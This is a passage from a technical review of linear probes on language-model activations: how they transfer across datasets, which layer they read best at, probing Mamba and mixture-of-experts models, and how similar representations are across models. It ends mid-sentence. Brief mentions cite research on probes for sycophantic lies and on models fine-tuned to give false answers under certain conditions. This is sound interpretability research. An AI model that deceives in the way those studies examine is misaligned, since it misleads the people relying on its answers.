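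Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a direction transfers between datasets in Llama 3.2 1B. They collected 11 datasets about broken rules or unsafe content, fitted a difference-in-means direction to ten and tested it on the eleventh, leaving out each dataset in turn. The average AUROC was 0.728 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.849 when the direction came from the same dataset. A classifier that used only word frequencies also averaged 0.728 on left-out datasets. The direction's AUROC was close to chance when they left out every safety dataset at once (0.55 on those datasets) or every dataset about compliance with rules (0.48).

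That experiment used one small model, so it does not show whether size helps. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on activations from seven text-embedding models, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the level of essays by language learners. Larger models generally did better on essays from the collections used for training, where average agreement with the true levels was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a collection left out of training, average agreement fell to 0.38, and no model was consistently best. Nonlinear probes also failed to generalize.

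This may overstate the problem. The nine collections covered seven languages and their raters used different methods, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would not have matched every label.

Bao and colleagues tested Llama probes on negated statements and found some evidence that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models. But readout can improve while transfer gets worse. Post-training lowered the error Wu and Wei measured on truth in both Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, whereas Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth transferred less well to sycophantic lies after post-training.

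## The depth at which a concept is easiest to read

A last-token probe reads a single layer, so its error depends on which layer the researcher picks. Researchers usually report the layer as a relative depth, such as 67% for layer 16 of 24. Some papers number layers from zero, which makes the same layer look slightly earlier, by about three percentage points in a 32-layer model.

### What "best layer" can mean

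Papers use "the best layer" for at least four different things:

- Onset: the first layer where a probe works at all. Reblitz-Richardson sets the bar at 60% accuracy.
- Peak: the layer where a probe has the lowest error on data like its training data.
- Transfer: the layer whose probe works best on other kinds of data.
- Intervention: the layer where steering or ablation changes the output most.

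Within one model, a probe can start working on one kind of statement many layers before it works on another. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for simple facts was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32, but it worked on negated facts only from the middle layers.

The best layer also depends on the concept. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, probes for whether an answer is correct did best in the middle of the network, while probes that separate refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the last layer. For correctness on obscure questions, probe accuracy at nearly every layer was within one standard deviation of the best.

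Sometimes probe accuracy does not peak at any layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished two kinds of task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, because the tasks used different words. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, which we could not have predicted from the probe's accuracy.

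### Truth in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei fitted a last-token probe for truth at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 100,000 labels each. The last column shows how much higher the error was at the final layer than at the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Extra error at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
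| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

In all seven models, error is close to chance at the first layer (0.40–0.48), falls to a minimum between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, and then rises again.

Relative depth shows no clear trend with model size. The rank correlation between the two is 0.57, and seven values in random order would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in five. Without the 72B model, the correlation drops to 0.31. Some of the differences are also tiny. The 1.5B and 7B models differ by about 3.6 points, which is one layer in a 28-layer model.

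The penalty for using the final layer does shrink with size, partly because the larger models have less error to begin with.

### Earlier layers in Llama

Bao and colleagues chose much earlier layers for their truth probes. They used layer 12 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 13 of 32 in Mistral 7B, 13 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and 33 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. They count layers from zero, which gives relative depths of 33–41%. Counting from one gives 35–44%. Neither range overlaps with the one for Qwen2.5.

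Model family is probably not the main reason. *DePass* (2025) fitted the same kind of probe to the same two datasets in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. In all three, accuracy improved with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used the same probes and datasets on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found a similar, roughly linear signal in all three.

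Bao and colleagues read the last token of the statement, while Wu and Wei read the last token of the chat template, which comes after the statement. Attention has to carry the information to that later token first, which could make the best layer deeper. But *DePass* read the final token of each prompt, with no mention of a chat template, and still got good results in fairly late layers, so token position may not be the whole explanation.

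A bigger difference is how Bao and colleagues chose the layer. For each layer, they divided the variance between the true and false classes by the variance within them, and took the layer with the highest ratio. They did not compare probe errors, so this method can miss a layer where a probe would be more accurate.

Suppose true statements average (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). In an early layer, the two coordinates vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 1, and the best linear probe, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first, gets about 8% of statements wrong. In a later layer, each coordinate has a variance of 9 within each class, but the two always rise and fall together by the same amount. The ratio drops to 1/9, but the probe makes no mistakes because the subtraction cancels all the variation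 within each class.

In Llama 2 7B, the ratio peaked clearly for only one of the six topics (Spanish translations), so little evidence supports the choice of layer 12.

The datasets matter too. On statements about animals, all four of Bao and colleagues' probes had a perfect AUROC at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. When probes are nearly perfect at many layers, their error barely distinguishes those layers, and the ratio selects just one of them. Wu and Wei's statements are much harder because they include obscure subjects and every false answer is true of some other subject. A model may need more layers to retrieve an obscure fact before it can represent whether the statement matches it.

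My best guess from this evidence is that the selection method and the difficulty of the statements explain most of the gap.

A direct test would be to fit probes to Wu and Wei's statements at both tokens in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then compare the layer with the lowest error to the one with the highest ratio.

### Do harder concepts need deeper layers?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that models represent simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They fitted linear probes at every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models, using nine datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning.

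They summarised each accuracy curve with two points. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. The converging point is where accuracy levels off, which they define as a change of less than 3% from one layer to the next. If accuracy runs 0.50, 0.52, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 over layers 0 to 7, the jumping point is layer 2 and the curve levels off at layer 5. (Their formula actually takes the last layer with a small change, which would be layer 7, but they report convergence in early layers, so they presumably used the first.)

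Accuracy on statements about cities, like some of those in Bao and colleagues' data, quickly became nearly perfect as depth increased. CounterFact, a harder set of factual statements and one of the two in *DePass*, required deeper layers. This comparison uses the same models for both kinds of statements, so it supports the idea that difficulty is one cause of the gap between Qwen2.5 and Llama.

The general claim that easier concepts can be read in earlier layers is weaker. Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy partly because probes could read it in early or middle layers, which makes the argument circular. They also measured difficulty independently, by how often three models gave correct written answers, but this measure doesn't match the depths well. The models averaged 94% on IMDb film reviews and 65% on CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, yet probe accuracy levelled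 off earlier on CommonClaim. An early plateau may only mean that the probe found some surface cue and later layers added nothing.

Accuracy usually levelled off at a smaller relative depth in larger models of the same family, with a few exceptions. This is compatible with Wu and Wei's results, since accuracy can level off earlier without the best layer moving. In Gemma 2B, adding a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the prompt, or storing the weights in 8 bits, made accuracy level off at a deeper layer.

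Results from GPT-2 differ. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) trained probes to tell whether a prompt was about sentiment, arithmetic or factual questions. Accuracy was highest around layers 5–6 in DistilGPT2, a compressed six-layer version of GPT-2. It rose steadily with depth in GPT-2 and approached 90% in the last layers of GPT-2 medium. However, a separate test of GPT-2 medium's final layer gave only 73%, so these layer-by-layer accuracies are approximate.

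### Why readability falls near the output

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2–16% on average depending on the model, and the best layer was often around the middle.

Skean and colleagues' explanation is that middle layers discard low-level detail but keep the information that matters. They measured this compression with an entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length along the i-th main direction. The entropy is 0.69 when two directions have equal shares and 0.33 when the shares are 90% and 10%. In models that predict the next token, entropy dips in the middle layers. The dip is much weaker in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Image models trained to predict the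 next part of an image show a similar dip, so the researchers attribute the dip to the training objective.

Skean and colleagues attribute the decline in the last layers to specialisation, because the final activation only has to predict the next token. Compression in the middle layers does not explain this decline by itself. Multilingual models show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work in which representations of different languages became more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the model, then less similar towards the last layers, which have to produce words in one particular language.

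Later layers write their predictions into the same residual stream that holds everything else. New variation along a concept's direction makes the concept harder for a linear probe to read if the probe cannot subtract that variation using other directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in OLMo models were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, but larger activations alone wouldn't hurt a probe, because it can use smaller weights.

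If specialisation is the cause, concepts that determine the next words should stay readable through the final layers. Refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and task type in GPT-2 both do. The truth of a statement matters less for the next token unless the prompt includes a question about it. Jin and colleagues included such a question, and accuracy on cities stayed high in the later layers. On two reasoning datasets, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, perhaps because the models were about to give wrong answers.

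### The best layer for steering

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, looked for representations of emotion in three models that process text, audio and images. The best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on audio or images transferred best to text at the last of its 28 layers. Steering towards joy at that layer had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

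Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle was about 26 times stronger, but they compare steering four layers together with steering one alone. Steering a single middle layer raised the measured probability of joy by 0.15, compared with 0.02 at the last layer, a ratio of about seven. The confidence interval for the middle layer just includes zero. The narrow range for steering is plausible, because few layers remain to act on a late change. But three models are too few to call it "an architectural invariant", as Wang and colleagues do.

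The best layers for reading a concept are sometimes also the best for steering it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. In MDLM, probes did best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5–7. In SEDD, which has a different training objective, layers 8–10 were best for both.

### Choosing a layer in a new model

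A layer number from one model is a poor guide to another, and even relative depth can mislead, since valence was clearest at opposite depths in Apertus and Gemma 4. For truth, the Qwen2.5 and Llama results together suggest searching from about 35% to 80% of the way through the layers. In their main experiments, Wu and Wei tried only five relative depths in most models (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0), which takes much less compute than fitting a probe at every layer. For refusal and other concepts closely tied to the output, the search should include the last layer. The best layer for steering has to be searched for separately, with random directions as a control.

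The layer should be chosen on data kept separate from the final test, and it is worth repeating the choice on different splits. Reblitz-Richardson found that the peak layer could change with the probe's random seed. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it, avoids the choice by averaging the probe scores from all layers. In all 18 conditions tested, averaging beat the single layer selected on the training data by 0.55–5.15 AUROC points, even when the same layer was selected on every split.

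## Recurrent, state-space and mixture-of-experts models

Recurrent networks represented some concepts linearly before the transformer existed. Examples include the word vectors behind the king − man + woman analogy and the sentiment unit reported in 2017. But the clearest known case of a network storing information in a form that linear probes cannot decode is also a recurrent model.

### Two places to look

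The attention layers of a transformer can return to the activations of any earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention, so each layer keeps a recurrent state s and updates it at every token:

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C s_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for token t, and y_t is the output that the layer processes further and adds to the residual stream. A sets how much of the old state remains, B sets what the layer writes into the state, and C sets what the layer reads out. D passes part of the input directly to the output. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, the inputs 4, 0 and 2 give the states 4, 2 and 3. In the final state, 1 comes from the first input and 2 from the last. In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can keep some inputs and discard others.

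Researchers can therefore probe either the residual stream or the recurrent state. The residual stream holds what the model has computed for the current token, while the state holds a compressed record of everything before it. A concept from earlier in the text can be present in the state but missing from the residual stream. Work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or whether they use superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

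### A list stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a recurrent design from 2014, to repeat lists. Each list had up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30. After a start signal, the network had to reproduce the list, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. They trained networks with memories of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million lists. The smallest network repeated 95% of new lists exactly, and those with 128 or more numbers repeated essentially all of them exactly.

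A GRU's gates control how much of each new input enters the memory. In the largest network, different gates closed abruptly at different positions in the list, which reserved separate parts of the memory for separate positions. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation", because the symbols lie in layers of decreasing scale.

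They also built a toy version in which each symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one, so the scales in a three-symbol list are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. If the letters a and b have perpendicular directions, the list "bab" puts 0.4 on a's direction and 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 on b's. To repeat the list, the network outputs the letter with the largest value, b, and subtracts 1 from b's value. That leaves 0.4 for a and 0.16 for b, so it outputs a, subtracts 0.4, and then outputs b.

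A linear probe cannot take this shortcut of removing one layer at a time. Here is what it would have to separate to tell whether the second letter is a:

| List | Value for a | Value for b | Second letter is a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bbb | 0 | 1.56 | No |
| bab | 0.4 | 1.16 | Yes |
| abb | 1 | 0.56 | No |
| aab | 1.4 | 0.16 | Yes |

The answer alternates as the value for a rises, so no single cut-off separates the answers. The value for b adds no information, because the two values always add up to 1.56.

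Csordás and colleagues tried three kinds of edit to find out what the real GRUs had learned. In the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position and swapped its contents between lists. In the second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. In the third, they replaced a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled by a factor that depended mainly on an exponential function of the position. They also trained probes to recover the whole list from the final memory. One of these, the "peeling" probe, removes one symbol at a time, as in the toy example.

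| Memory size | Edit: position subspaces | Edit: pair subspaces | Edit: magnitude | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

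The two smallest networks use the magnitude code, and the two largest have a linear subspace for each position. The magnitude edit also works on the large networks, probably because it can scale each number in the memory differently, which lets it imitate their abrupt gates. The evidence against linear structure in the small networks is therefore that the linear edits and probes fail there, not that the magnitude edit works.

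The code also depends on feedback. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own output during the repeat phase, a network with a hidden state of 64 numbers still solved the task, and a linear probe now recovered 89% of the lists. A network of that size therefore has enough room for a linear code. Peeling becomes an option when each output is fed back as an input.

By Garg and colleagues' distinction, the toy memory is a linear representation, because it is a weighted sum of directions, but it is not linearly accessible. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found something similar in recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-symbol lists using a memory of 256 numbers. They approximated each network's memory as a sum of vectors, one for each pairing of a symbol with a position. When they replaced the real memory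 with this approximation, the output half of the network produced the correct list 99.97% of the time on average. But linear probes could not recover the symbols at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs.

These networks are counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but they are much weaker evidence about large language models. The task suits the code unusually well, because a network that has to return symbols in order can remove the first before it needs the second, whereas a language model may need any earlier fact at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not look for the code in transformers or state-space models. They argue that large models are also short of space, since they have far more features than dimensions. However, superposition is another way to deal with that shortage.

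The result weakens one argument for linearity in large models. Gurnee and Tegmark, and later Wu and Wei, found that small neural networks read concepts hardly any better than linear probes did. But this comparison can miss a code that has to be read in several steps. In the GRU with 64 numbers, a neural network probe recovered only 4% of the lists, even though the memory contained nearly all of them.

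### Unspoken concepts in Mamba

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent model based on a simplified form of attention. The researchers steered the models with contrastive vectors, decoded predictions from intermediate layers, and looked for correct answers inside models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions. The methods mostly worked, and using the recurrent state improved some of them.

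In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared the residual stream with the recurrent state in three generations of Mamba. Their prompts require the model to use a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" should lead to "Canada" by way of Seattle.

They read these concepts with a Jacobian lens, a method first used on transformers. The lens is a matrix that describes the average effect of small changes in an activation on the final activation. Hernandez and colleagues' maps for factual relations use the same kind of average, but the lens averages over 1,000 ordinary texts instead of examples of one relation. Multiplying an activation or a state by this matrix, then applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, ranks every token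 in the vocabulary. The lens uses no concept labels, so it cannot memorise them as a trained probe can.

The table gives the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the concept's best rank at any layer. A best rank below 100th scores 0. The last column is a control in which the researchers scrambled the state's coordinates. The tasks are sorted by the difference between the state's score and the residual stream's.

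| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Residual stream and scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

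The state did better than the residual stream on all six tasks, though on poetry the scores were tiny and a scrambled state did almost as well. Adding the state and residual stream readouts together beat the residual stream alone on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and on five in both versions of Mamba-3. Probing only the residual stream would therefore have underestimated what these models represent linearly.

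The state and the residual stream also differ in how long a concept stays readable. At layer 28 of 64, "Seattle" ranked first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the last token. Wang and Reid chose this example, and they also give an opposite one. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never reached the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

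Late in lists of 80 words, an average of 7.5 earlier words were among the state's top five predictions at some layer in Mamba-1, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. The average was 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size. Pythia has less need to carry old words forward, because its attention layers can go back to them.

### Naming a concept and using it

Wang and Reid then edited the concepts, changing the residual stream and the state together in the recurrent models. In the first test, the edit only had to bring a new concept, such as Brazil in place of Canada, into the model's top five next tokens. In the second, the model had to use the new concept. For example, if the edit changed the unstated step from Brazil to Mexico, the answer should become "Spanish".

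They used two kinds of edit, swaps and guarded steering. A swap exchanges the activation's coordinates along the old and new concepts' directions. If the coordinates are 1 for Canada (the old concept) and 3 for Brazil (the new one), the swap makes them 3 and 1, which moves the activation away from Brazil. Guarded steering always moves the activation towards the new concept, by an amount that depends on the size of the old coordinate. In this example, it gives 0 for Canada and 4 for Brazil if the directions are perpendicular. The table includes Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

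| Model | Names the new concept, swap | Names the new concept, guarded steering | Two-step answers correct before editing | Two-step answers redirected by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | 75% | 19 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 19% | 96% | 20 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 34% | 99% | 25 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 28% | 93% | 27 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 49 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

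The directions clearly affect the output, but mostly by making the model name the concept. When a question asked for a first name, guarded steering from Einstein to Newton tended to produce "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the state alone redirected 16 of 90 answers, while steering both the state and the residual stream redirected none.

Recurrence is probably not the reason for the low redirection rates, since Pythia, a transformer, did no better than the Mamba models. All four models could answer fewer than a third of the questions before any edit. A model that cannot reliably get from Brazil to the final answer is unlikely to do better when an edit replaces Brazil with Mexico.

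### A final state that looked empty

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, reached a much more negative conclusion about Mamba's state. They expected the final state of Mamba-130M to be a ready-made summary of the sentence, since the model has processed all of it by that point. They trained small neural network probes on that state and, for comparison, on the layer's outputs averaged across all tokens.

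On CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the probe on the final state labelled all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels, was 0.000 in all three runs. The probe on the averaged outputs reached 0.253. Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the geometry of the states, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

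That explanation is incomplete. On film-review sentiment, the same kind of final state gave 79.0% accuracy in a single run, against 84.4% for the averaged outputs, so the states cannot be effectively identical. A linear probe can also work when all the vectors share a large component, because its constant b can cancel that component. The remaining differences may have been too small for the probe to learn from in ten passes through the data. Rescaling each coordinate across sentences before training would test this.

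The two Mamba studies also read the state differently. Mamba-130M keeps 16 state numbers for each channel, and Wagh and Singh averaged them into one. The model combines them using C, which gives them different weights. If two of these numbers are 3 and −3, their average is 0, but weights of 1 and −1 give 6. Wang and Reid kept every number and derived the weights from the model's own computation. They also used models about 12 to 20 times as large, took the best of 23 or 63 layers, and looked for single words instead of a judgement about a whole sentence. I suspect the averaging matters most, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

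### Truth in mixture-of-experts models and hybrids

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in each layer with many MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to an ordinary residual stream, so a linear probe works as it does in a dense model. Model size becomes ambiguous, however, because a model such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

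Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes for truth to five such base models, with a million labels each. For two of them, the scaling law for ordinary "dense" models in the same family predicts an error at either size:

| Model | Measured error | Predicted from total size | Predicted from active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
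| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 0.092 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | 0.058 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 0.070 | – | – |

Both measured errors lie between the two predictions, closer to the prediction based on total size. By interpolation along the scaling laws, the Qwen model is about as easy to read as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, and the Gemma model as one with 15 billion. The parameters not used for a given token therefore seem to help, perhaps because they let the model store more facts.

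The exact position between the two sizes is uncertain. The Gemma model's error is 0.015 above the prediction from its total size, but one dense Gemma 4 model's error is 0.018 from the same fitted line. For Qwen3.5, the 0.028 is an extrapolation, because the largest dense base model in the fit has 9 billion parameters. It may be slightly too low, since a post-trained dense model with 27 billion parameters had an error of 0.036, compared with 0.032 on the fitted line.

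The last three models are also hybrids. Kimi-Linear replaces most of its attention with a recurrent form, and the two Nemotron models use Mamba-2 layers. Truth is readable from the residual stream in all three. Kimi-Linear has 48 billion parameters, but its error falls between those of OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The study includes no dense models from the same family, so either its training or its architecture could be the reason. In Nemotron-H, an earlier hybrid family without experts, truth also became easier to read with size. The slope α was 0.42, within the range of the five main families, but this estimate uses only two model sizes. Wu and Wei did not probe the recurrent states, though Wang and Reid's results suggest that more could be found there.

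There is less evidence on other large open mixture-of-experts models. Fu and colleagues found periodic patterns in how Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 represent numbers, but these patterns are in the input vectors, which no expert has processed. Berdnikov and Liokumovich's map of the night sky was poor in gpt-oss-120b but good in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both models use experts, so experts alone do not explain the poor map.

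Zhang and McCoy tested the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." Linear probes at the full stop identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang and McCoy copied activations from one prompt into another, a method called patching. They then replaced one of the real activations with a version built by adding a vector for the change of subject. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the two kinds of patching had a correlation of 0.9999.

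Edits are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, changing an activation at one layer can change which experts later layers select. A steering vector may work because later layers read the concept from it, or because it sends the token to different experts. Repeating the edit with the original choice of experts held fixed would distinguish these two explanations.

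## Why separately trained models arrive at similar geometry

Researchers have used linear probes to find concepts in transformers, Mamba models and mixture-of-experts models, but they usually fit a new probe to each model. Success with separate probes does not show whether the models arrange concepts in the same way, and comparing the probes' raw coordinates cannot show it either.

Suppose that in one model, positive sentiment points along (1, 0) and truth along (0.6, 0.8). A second model is identical except that every activation is rotated by 90° and later weights reverse the rotation. Sentiment now points along (0, 1) and truth along (−0.8, 0.6). The two sentiment directions have a cosine similarity of 0, although the models produce the same text. In both models, however, the cosine similarity between sentiment and truth is 0.6.

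Researchers therefore compare how activations relate to each other within each model. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, they subtract the average activation over a set of texts, take the dot product of every pair of activations, and put the results in a table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, each treated as one long list. It is 1 for the two models above because rotation doesn't change dot products.

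*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured CKA among 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 2 and Pythia. CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs at the same relative depth, dropping slightly near the last layers. The models resembled one another more than they resembled static word embeddings, so they share more than the word co-occurrence patterns those embeddings capture.

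Context also changed words' activations in similar ways across models. Hu and colleagues compared each word's activation in a neutral prompt with its activation in prompts about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. No single direction described these shifts, since the main one explained only 7–15% of their variation. But words that shifted similarly in one model tended to shift similarly in another. To predict a word's shift in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found which other words shifted similarly in Qwen2.5 7B and took a weighted average of those words' shifts in Llama. The predictions were clearly better than when the weights were shuffled.

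Some of these models were not trained independently. Mistral AI made its three Ministral 3 models by shrinking a larger Mistral model and training them to imitate it, and Google also trained both Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger one. These links cannot explain the similarity between models from different developers, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Mapping one model onto another

A stricter test is to learn a linear map from one model's activations to another's and see whether the second model can use the mapped activations. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fitted affine maps between the final activations of different models. In its hybrid models, Qwen processes the text, the map converts Qwen's final activation, and Llama's output layer predicts the next token from the result.

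On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% on its own and 68% through Llama 3 8B's output layer. Llama scored 58% on its own, and through Qwen's output layer it scored 48% in one experiment and 58% in another. Qwen also scored 68% through the output layer of Gemma 3 270M, which scored only 22% on its own. This is an easy test because the output layer only has to convert an answer Qwen has already computed into one of four letters.

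Free text was harder for the hybrids. The best ones wrote coherent answers, but language model judges scored them only 60–70% as high as ordinary models. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, answer quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same way. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in successful pairs and at most 24% in failed pairs.

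The accuracy of the maps also depended on the text used to fit them. For models that turn a whole text into one vector, using a map fitted to the task's own text usually lowered classification accuracy by less than two percentage points. With a map fitted to unrelated text, accuracy at sorting DBpedia entries by topic was 54–80%, compared with 99% for the target model's own vectors.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that models correspond only in the last one or two layers, because maps from earlier layers gave 0% accuracy. But they appear to have sent the mapped activations straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. A middle-layer activation might fail that test even in its own model.

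Other experiments did find correspondence in the middle layers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps between residual streams to transfer features from small models to large ones. Sadeghi and Becker took their steering directions from slightly before the middle, and these also kept some of their effect when mapped between models.

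The strongest evidence comes from models trained on different languages with no shared text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied small transformers trained on one language each. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentence pairs. They also fitted a single rotation to about 4,000 sentence pairs. With the rotation, the nearest match for a new sentence at the last layer was its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. For English and French, this rate peaked at 98.1% at layer 8 of 12.

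The same rotation could also transfer facts between models. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for one country, rotated it, and inserted it in place of another country's name in a question to the German model. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they inserted the German model's own activation and about 50% when they inserted random noise. Across five languages, rotated activations succeeded in 66–85% of cases. This measure is lenient because the capital only has to become more probable, not become the model's top answer.

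### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They reported that more capable vision models had more similar representations, and that vision models' representations were becoming more similar to those of language models.

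The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for model width and for searching for the best pair of layers. Wu and Khosla (2026) report in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* that this removed most of the trend in overall similarity, but that more capable models still agreed more on which items are close neighbours. According to a further critique cited by Zhou and colleagues, even the comparison of neighbours can change with the number of items tested.

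Wu and Khosla measured how closely 16 language models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, agree on which sentences are similar. They ranked pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 for the closest neighbours. Some drop is expected, because the distances between close neighbours differ little and small errors can reverse their order. Still, a high overall correlation can hide disagreement about fine distinctions.

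An explanation therefore has to account for a broadly similar arrangement of concept directions across models, not identical directions. A linear map can often translate one model's arrangement into another's.

### If two models make the same predictions

One explanation starts from the fact that these models learn to predict similar text. As before, λ(x) is the final activation for text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector for token y. For any fixed token y₀, the log-odds of y against y₀ are

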